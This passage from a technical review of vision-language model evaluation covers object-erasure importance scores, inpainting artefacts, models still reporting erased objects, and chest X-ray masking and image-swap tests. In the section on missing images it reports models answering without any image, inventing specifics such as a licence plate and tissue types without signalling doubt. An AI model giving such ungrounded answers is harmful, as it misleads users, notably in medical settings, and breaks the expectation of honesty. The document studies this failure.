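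A separate language model, E, turns each description into a vector. If d₁ to d_N are the descriptions of the original and d′₁ to d′_N those of the version without object o, then

importance of o = 1 − (1/N²) · sum over all j and k of cos(E(dⱼ), E(d′ₖ))

With five descriptions of each image, this averages 25 cosines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 0.70 when the rod is missing and 0.85 when the bird is missing. The rod then has an importance of 0.30 and the bird 0.15.

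Even an object that makes no difference gets a value above zero, because two descriptions of the same photograph are rarely identical. This has little effect on how objects rank within a scene but affects comparisons across scenes more. If people describe a scene in many different ways, every object in it will look important.

The formula measures what people and models write, not how well a given caption matches an image. A model could recognize the fishing rod, give "a fishing rod" a high matching score, and still leave the rod out of a one-sentence description.

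### How closely models agree with people

To measure how well people agree, Wen and colleagues split the descriptions of each edited image into two groups of about five and calculated every object's importance separately for each group. The same object ranked as most important in both groups in 73 percent of scenes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the first group on the most important object in 57 to 65 percent of scenes. Choosing an object at random would match in 25 percent, given the mix of scenes with three to six objects.

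The full rankings show a similar gap. Kendall's τ is the share of object pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.58 between the two groups of people and 0.37 to 0.51 between models and people. Assuming no ties, the two groups of people agreed on the order of about 79 percent of pairs, and models agreed with people on about 69 to 76 percent.

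The comparison probably favours people somewhat. Wen and colleagues split only the descriptions of the edited images, so both human groups seem to have used the same ten descriptions of the original. If those ten mentioned the bird unusually often, the bird would look more important in both groups' results, whereas each model was compared using its own descriptions. For each object, the human value is also an average of 50 cosines, while a model's value is an average of only 25. The number of descriptions may well matter, because seven open models agreed with people clearly less when they wrote a single description per image, always choosing the most probable next word.

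Wen and colleagues also checked whether the gap comes from scenes where people disagree. They estimated how often single individuals' descriptions, one for each version of a scene, point to the same object as everyone's descriptions combined, and divided the scenes into quarters.

| Agreement on the most important object, in percent | Average of 19 models | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter where individuals were least consistent | 33.8 | 28.6 |
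| Second quarter | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| Third quarter | 73.5 | 98.7 |
| Quarter where individuals were most consistent | 91.8 | 100.0 |

The gap is absent only in the first quarter. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same descriptions determine both a scene's quarter and how much the groups agree. When individuals nearly always point to the same object, two groups can hardly disagree. The last row still shows that the models found the most important object in 92 percent of the scenes where it was obvious to people.

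Programs that only detect prominent objects do much worse. U²-Net, which learned from people's outlines of the most noticeable things in photographs, picked the right object in at most 48 percent of scenes. So the models' choices reflect more than how much an object stands out, even though they fall short of human agreement.

### Size, position and people

To find out what the models rely on, Wen and colleagues correlated the importance of each of the 1,306 erased objects with its area, its closeness to the centre, its low-level saliency (how strongly it contrasts with its surroundings in brightness, colour and orientation), and whether it was a person. Importance rose more steeply with size, centrality and saliency for models than for people. Whether the object was a person had less effect on importance for models than for people.

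The larger effect of size fits the higher CLIPScores that captions of large objects receive, but here it can't come simply from erasing more pixels, because people saw the same edited images. Noise in the human data could explain some of the difference. Different people described each version of a scene, and differences between them unrelated to the erased object weaken every correlation, which would make people look less sensitive to size, centrality and saliency. Noise can't explain why people were more sensitive to the removal of a person, so this result is the most convincing of the four.

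Models that depended more on size than people did also tended to agree less with people about the most important object (r = −0.61 across the 19 models). Wen and colleagues call size the dominant factor behind the gap, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The p-value of 0.021 would not be significant after correcting for testing four properties, and the 19 models belong to only six families, whose members probably behave alike in many ways. The correlations for the other three properties are also negative but weaker.

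It is also unclear why models respond less to the removal of a person. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the models may mention people less often to begin with, or may keep mentioning people who are no longer there. Comparing how often the two sets of descriptions contain a word for a person would distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether the editor changed the descriptions

An inpainting program fills the erased area with new content, which can end up in the description. Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, demonstrated this with three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They masked or degraded part of a photograph, usually the centre, let the generator rebuild it, and gave the original and the rebuilt image to captioning models. In the captions, a brown cow became a horse, a plane became a truck,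 and a man became a woman. Captions tended to be worse when the reconstruction was less faithful.

Of the 100 worst captions of Flickr photographs, 98 had lost details such as colours or clothing, 85 were wrong or vague about who was in the picture, and 29 replaced the main object with something else. These are extreme cases, so the shares don't apply to rebuilt images in general.

The experiment also differs from erasing an object because, for the Flickr photographs, Stable Diffusion received the original caption as its prompt and so was meant to restore the missing content. A caption that mentions a horse may correctly describe a horse that the generator drew in place of the cow. The study therefore shows that generated content gets into captions, but not that removing an object cleanly would distort them.

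To address this kind of objection, Wen and colleagues erased all 1,306 objects again with MAT, an older inpainting program with a very different design, and had the 19 models describe the new images. The gap between models and people remained, as did the differences in sensitivity to all four properties, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Nano Banana 2.

However, all 16,603 human descriptions are of the originals and the versions made with Nano Banana 2, whereas the models in the second test described MAT's images. That alone could keep the models' descriptions from matching the people's, especially since MAT sometimes leaves visible traces. A fair repetition would also need people to describe MAT's images.

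Changing the program also doesn't rule out faults that the two programs share. Both worked from the same masks, and MAT fills only the masked region, so a shadow that falls outside the mask stays in the picture. Both may also add a new object, and a larger mask leaves more room for one. If a program replaces the rod with a stick, the change in the descriptions reflects both the missing rod and the new stick. The people who checked the images had to say only whether the object was gone, not whether anything new had appeared.

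Wen and colleagues measured how much Nano Banana 2 changed the pixels outside the mask. These changes were only weakly related to the size of the erased object (r = −0.17 for a measure that is higher when fewer changes occur). They affected people's and models' descriptions about equally, except that one model was less sensitive to them than people were. Large unintended changes are therefore unlikely to explain the models' reliance on size. But a faint shadow would barely affect the measure because it covers few pixels, and the measure excludes whatever the editor drew inside the mask.

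People can notice the edits. Luo and Guo used Nano Banana 2 for 64 percent of their edited images and an eraser tool for the rest. Three annotators, who knew that some images were edited but not which, rated signs of editing from 1 to 5. The edited images averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4. A simple classifier could tell edited images from originals just as well from a distant part of the picture, so the traces can't all be where the object was removed. These traces may not change the descriptions, and if they are similar in every edited version of a scene, they won't change the ranking of its objects.

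Merlo and colleagues erased an object and generated a new one of the same kind in its place, such as a new laptop for the old one. Models named the new objects slightly better than the originals, possibly because subtle artefacts made them stand out.

The most direct check is a placebo edit, which uses the same program to repaint a patch of empty background. Mohammad and Younis (2026) did this in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* with LaMa, another inpainting program, and two small models that answered whether an object was in the image. Erasing the object typically moved the log-odds of "yes" (the raw value z before the sigmoid) by 2.8 to 3.8. Repainting a patch of background of about the same size moved them by 0.32 to 0.41, roughly a tenth as much.

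This suggests that editing has a real but small effect, at least for simple questions. Open descriptions might be more sensitive to it. Wen and colleagues could have answered much of the objection by adding one placebo version of each scene, which would also have shown how large the importance value is when nothing has been removed.

### Using the same images to test matching scores

The images in Wen and colleagues' public data would suit the four-way comparison of phrase and region. An experimenter would take a description that mentions the fishing rod, with and without that phrase, and score both versions against the original photograph and the one with the rod erased.

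Instead of random masks, the controls could be other edited versions of the same scene, each with an object removed that the caption doesn't mention. These images went through the same editor and also lost a real object, so they are a closer comparison than a randomly placed grey box. They work best when the unmentioned objects are about as large and central as the mentioned one.

The human descriptions allow a second test that needs no rewriting. If d describes the original image I and d′ the edited image I′, then

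s(d, I) − s(d, I′) − s(d′, I) + s(d′, I′)

is positive when the descriptions fit their own images better than each other's. A fixed penalty for edited images cancels out here too. The descriptions come from different people and differ in many ways, so the value should be averaged over all pairs. It would show whether a model's scores follow the change in meaning that people saw, rather than just the loss of one noun.

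### Objects that models still report

A low importance value can mean that an object contributes little to a description, or that the model keeps describing the object after it has been erased. Wen and colleagues saw examples of the latter, and other studies have measured how often it happens.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used LaMa to erase objects from COCO photographs before their experiments on hidden patches. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 wrongly reported the erased object in 56 to 70 percent of cases when asked "Is there a … in the image?", and in 27 to 45 percent when asked to list all the objects in the image. The yes-or-no question therefore causes many of the false reports, perhaps because it names the object or because these models tend to answer "yes".

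Mohammad and Younis separated a general habit of saying "yes" from the effect of the scene. They erased an object but left things that usually accompany it, then asked about the erased object and about an unrelated object that had never been there. Across 30 models, the average probability of a wrong answer was 27 percentage points higher for the erased object. That habit should raise both probabilities, so the difference comes from the scene or from traces of the object.

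To look for traces of the erased objects, they ran an object detector on their 100 edited images, and it still found the erased object in 20 of them. Without those images, the difference fell from 27 to 23 points and the ranking of the models hardly changed, so shadows and other remains seem to explain only a small part of the difference. However, the detector may miss a faint shadow, or detect an object based only on its surroundings.

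A visible mask doesn't seem to prevent such reports. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model reported the missing object in 61.2 percent of masked images and 64.8 percent of inpainted images. The two sets contain different images, so the similar rates don't prove that inpainting makes no difference. Further training to remove spurious correlations reduced the rates to between 12 and 23 percent.

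Newer models still have this problem when the missing thing is part of an object. In October 2026, Luo and Guo asked nine models whether a removed part, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40 to 70 percent of the edited images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. People answered correctly for 98 percent, but that figure is somewhat inflated because Luo and Guo used the same people's answers to choose which images to re-edit. The models were right 94 to 100 percent of the time on the unedited photographs, so they could recognize the parts when they were present.

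Luo and Guo also asked five of the models to list the visible parts, with a question that named none. The removed part was missing from the list for 51 to 80 percent of the edited images. But the models also left out 10 to 14 percent of the parts that were present. After subtracting these omissions, the results were close to those for the direct question. So the wording of the question explains much less for parts of objects than it did for whole objects in older models.

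### Removing the object inside the model

In their main experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues hid the object's patches only after the image encoder had processed the whole photograph, and the models still named 19 to 33 percent of the objects. Comparing this with the results when the object is erased from the photograph itself helps to show where the information used to name it came from.

This experiment was meant to include only objects that the models recognized in the original and no longer reported after LaMa erased them. The scene alone is therefore unlikely to explain the names that remained, and leakage into neighbouring patches is a more likely explanation. But the selection can't have worked exactly as described. If it had used the same question as the test, the models would have named every object in the complete photographs, yet they named only 58 to 83 percent.

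Drawing a box around the object depended even more on the object's own patches. The success rate, averaged over three standards of accuracy, fell from 35.3 to 5.9 percent for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and from 72.6 to 11.3 percent for InternVL3.5. The neighbouring patches may contain enough information to name a motorcycle but not enough to locate its edges.

InternVL3.5 also shows that a removal inside the model can miss a second copy of the same information. The model processes a small overview of the image and several enlarged sections. Hiding the object in the overview lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, and hiding it in the enlarged sections lowered it by 6.6. Hiding it in both lowered accuracy by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

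Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two views as complementary rather than redundant. For naming, though, the numbers look more like redundancy, as when CLIP needs only one of the two motorcycles. An experimenter who hid only one view would wrongly conclude that the object's patches hardly matter. Erasing the object from the photograph avoids this mistake because it removes the object from both views.

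## Taking the whole image away: models that answer as if they had seen it

Models often report an object even after it has been erased from a photograph. A more extreme test withholds the whole photograph. A model asked "What is the license plate number shown?" without an image should reply that it can't see an image. Many models answer anyway, and on some benchmarks they are right nearly half the time. That makes it risky to conclude that a region didn't matter just because hiding it left the answer unchanged.

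### Describing images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models such as GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching any images. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to floor plans, and GPT-5 judged the responses. On average, the models answered more than 60 percent of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

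The answers were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the license plate as "BYR 3342", from Texas. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Somewhat newer models behave similarly. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired questions with black images and with real images that didn't belong to them. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty for about 76 percent of these unsuitable images, and GPT-5.4 for about 97 percent (shares calculated from the paper's figures). When the prompt also asked whether the image was related, unrelated or blank, the two models wrongly accepted only about 15 and 24 percent, respectively. They can therefore recognize most unsuitable images, but they rarely show it when asked an ordinary question.

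### How far the question alone goes

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. The table shows results for three of the models on three benchmarks. The accuracies without images were calculated from the published numbers of correct answers.

| Correct answers in percent, without / with images | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
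|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

In seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs in the table, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Asadi and colleagues say this was always so, but Gemini-3-Pro is an exception on the first two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for instance, it scored 32.1 percent without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

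The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 kept 63 percent of its accuracy on this benchmark, but subtracting 25 points from its scores with and without images lowers that share to 45 percent. That is still a large share for a benchmark whose designers tried to remove questions that a model could answer from text.

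Some of the accuracy that remains without images comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's no-image accuracy on both benchmarks they tried this on, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suspect that the models learned the datasets' patterns, and perhaps some test questions, from public data. The prompts in their main benchmark tests also name the dataset, so the no-image scores probably overstate what a model could infer from the question alone.

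Questions can also contain patterns that people don't notice. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading multimodal models, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

The result of a no-image test depends on what the prompt says about the image. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt explained that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models have separate ways of answering, one for guessing and one for behaving as if an image were there. But that prompt also asked for reasons, so awareness of the missing image may not explain the whole difference.

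### Two readings of an unchanged answer

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest how a model could arrive at such answers. Ordinary training contains no examples of missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model what to do with them. They suppose that it answers as if averaging over the images that would be likely for the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = sum over images v of p(answer | question, v) · p(v | question)

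If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model in effect answers as if it had seen that kind. The formula is an assumption about the model's behaviour, and they didn't test whether the model works this way internally.

The same reasoning applies to a hidden region, except that the model can now use the rest of the image too. Suppose a grey box covers the motorcycle and the question is "What is the man riding?" The model may guess the motorcycle from what is still visible and give the same answer as before. If the question were about the weather, the answer would also stay the same, but because the region never mattered. An experimenter can't tell from an unchanged answer alone whether the model guessed what was hidden or didn't need it.

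Unusual images make it easier to tell whether the model used the hidden region. If the man is riding a cow and the model answers "a motorcycle" once the cow is hidden, the region did matter, and the model has guessed a more likely object. Merlo and colleagues used the same idea when they replaced objects with ones that fit the scene less well.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that models reach unsupported answers either by answering directly from patterns in the text or by building an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answering from that. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal values of two models to detect such answers. The classifiers worked best on a radiology benchmark whose questions can rarely be answered from text.

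Unchanged answers also make their labels ambiguous. They label a response unsupported if the model gives the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. But a model that reads an X-ray correctly, and would have guessed correctly without it, gets the same label as one that ignored the X-ray.

### No image, a blank image or the wrong image

An experimenter can take away the content of an image in at least three ways, and each tests something different.

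Sending no image shows how well the model can do from the words alone, including any hints in the prompt. Testing the same model with and without the image is better than comparing it with a separate text-only model. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* that two such models may also differ in size, and that extra parameters can improve results even if the visual information is irrelevant.

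A blank image keeps the usual input format but contains nothing to recognize, so it tests whether the model responds to the lack of content. But blank images are easy to detect, and a model may treat one as evidence that the object is absent.

Replacing a question's image with a real one from another question tests whether the answer depends on that particular image, while still giving the model a normal-looking picture. The Perceptual Score, a measure Sim and colleagues describe, applies this test to a whole benchmark by shuffling the images among the questions and recording how much accuracy falls. The test gets harder as the wrong image becomes more like the right one.

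Ahmed and colleagues used blank and wrong images both to test models and to train them to decline to answer. Their 1,000 test questions came from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames. They asked each question four times, with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. During training, the model learned to answer when the image was right and to decline in the other three cases.

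Across 15 training runs on ten base models, this lowered the rate of ungrounded answers from 45.0–88.2 percent to 2.9–18.1 percent. An ungrounded answer treats an unsuitable image as if it supported the answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers, black image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
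| Ungrounded answers, wrong image from another domain | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Ungrounded answers, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wrongly declined, right image | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Most of the remaining errors involve plausible wrong images, such as another patient's X-ray. People found these difficult too. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to such images, but only 13 of 140 responses to black images.

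Before training, the rate of ungrounded responses may look lower for wrong images than for black ones partly because of how Ahmed and colleagues counted. They didn't count a response as ungrounded if it correctly described the wrong image, and a black image has little to describe. The rates are probably too high overall, since human annotators agreed with only about 60 percent of the automatic judge's positive verdicts.

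A model that passes a blank-image test can still give ungrounded answers when shown the wrong image. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model on right and black images only, its rate of ungrounded answers fell to zero for black images but was 91.6 percent for wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image didn't help much either; the overall rate was 77.3 percent. The model had to be trained on unsuitable images paired with refusals.

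A model that can decline to answer isn't necessarily easier to study with masks. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images, one trained model declined 63 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. A refusal after masking could therefore mean that the model needed the hidden region, or just that the picture looked damaged.

### Swapping and covering chest X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared image swaps with region masks on the same models. The current version of the study tests eight systems with public weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. Five systems use images and text, two receive only text, and one is a classifier that uses only the image. The first version also included GPT-5.

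The researchers ran two swaps, each replacing the original X-ray with one from another patient. In the first, the new X-ray has the same finding, so a model that reads it should give the same answer as before. In the second, only one of the two X-rays has the finding, so the answer should change. The second swap is the main test, and the first shows how often answers change for other reasons.

For 452 questions, a radiologist had marked the region that shows the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues covered this region with a black rectangle. As a control, they then covered a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many correct answers changed. The figures for the swaps are calculated from separate results for women and men. Those for the first swap include questions about sentences from radiology reports.

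| Correct answers that changed, in percent | Swap, same label | Swap, opposite label | Marked region covered | Control region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 19 | 54 | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22 | 48 | 18 | 14 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image-only classifier | 18 | 60 | 6 | 3 |

The first three models use the X-ray, since the opposite-label swap changed more than twice as many answers as the same-label swap. But about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever the image showed. The fifth multimodal model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 14 percent of its answers after one swap and 15 percent after the other, so its answers hardly depended on the finding.

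The opposite-label swap changed 60 percent of the image-only classifier's correct answers, but covering the marked region changed only 6 percent. The classifier probably uses evidence spread over the whole X-ray. Because it receives no text, its unchanged answers after masking can't be guesses from the question.

Two radiologists also often kept their answers when they judged 100 X-rays that showed a finding, with and without the black rectangle. Covering the marked region changed 38 percent of one radiologist's correct answers and 13 percent of the other's, compared with 21 to 28 percent for the three multimodal models that use the image. The marked regions partly explain this, since one radiologist thought that only half of them covered the finding's main location. Some findings also had several marked regions, and the rectangle covered only one of them.

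Removing the X-ray altogether was less informative. When the same three models received random noise or an unrelated photograph, they answered "no" to every question about a finding. That would give an accuracy of 54 percent on the study's 1,400 questions with a mix of present and absent findings, and zero on the 452 questions where the finding was always present. The text-only version of MedGemma instead answered "yes" to 93 percent of the questions about findings. It scored 92 percent on those 452 questions but did no better than chance on the mixed set. Accuracy without a usable image can therefore reflect a model's default answer and the mix of questions more than the model's knowledge.

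### What carries over to matching scores

These experiments test question answering, and only some of their findings apply to caption matching. A contrastive model's image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so the word "motorcycle" can't help it infer a hidden motorcycle, although the rest of the photograph still can.

Cross-encoders and generative scorers don't have this protection. A model that rates a caption by the probability of answering "Yes" is given a question that names what the mask hides. Default answers also matter, as shown by UNITER, which tended to accept captions when it was given no image.

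A contrastive encoder also can't decline. It returns a cosine for every picture, however unsuitable, and without a picture there is no vector to compare. A black image does produce a score, but there is no reason to treat that score as zero, since black may fit "a road at night" better than "a beach". The most useful baseline is the caption's average score with real but wrong images J:

margin = s(c, I) − average over wrong images J of s(c, J)

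Unrelated images, used earlier to correct for grammar and length when a phrase is removed from a caption, also provide a baseline for judging the size of a drop from masking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motorcycle caption scores 0.30 with its own photograph and an average of 0.20 with photographs of other roads, a margin of 0.10. If covering the motorcycle lowers the score to 0.24, the caption loses 0.06, or 60 percent of its margin. A random mask is still needed to measure how much of that loss comes from masking itself rather than from hiding the motorcycle.

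In Miah and colleagues' tests of contrastive encoders, the results depended heavily on the choice of wrong images. They measured how often the right image for a question scored higher than a wrong one, where chance is 50 percent. With SigLIP's cosine, the right image scored higher 94.5 percent of the time when the wrong images came from another domain, but 79.5 percent when they came from the same domain. With a score based on CLIP, it scored higher 49.7 percent of the time when both images were chest X-rays. Masking part of an X-ray would reveal little about how this score matches text to images, because the score doesn't distinguish the right X-ray from a wrong one.

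Captions should identify a photograph better than these questions do. "A man rides a motorcycle on a road" includes the most identifying word, "motorcycle", which "What is the man riding?" leaves out.
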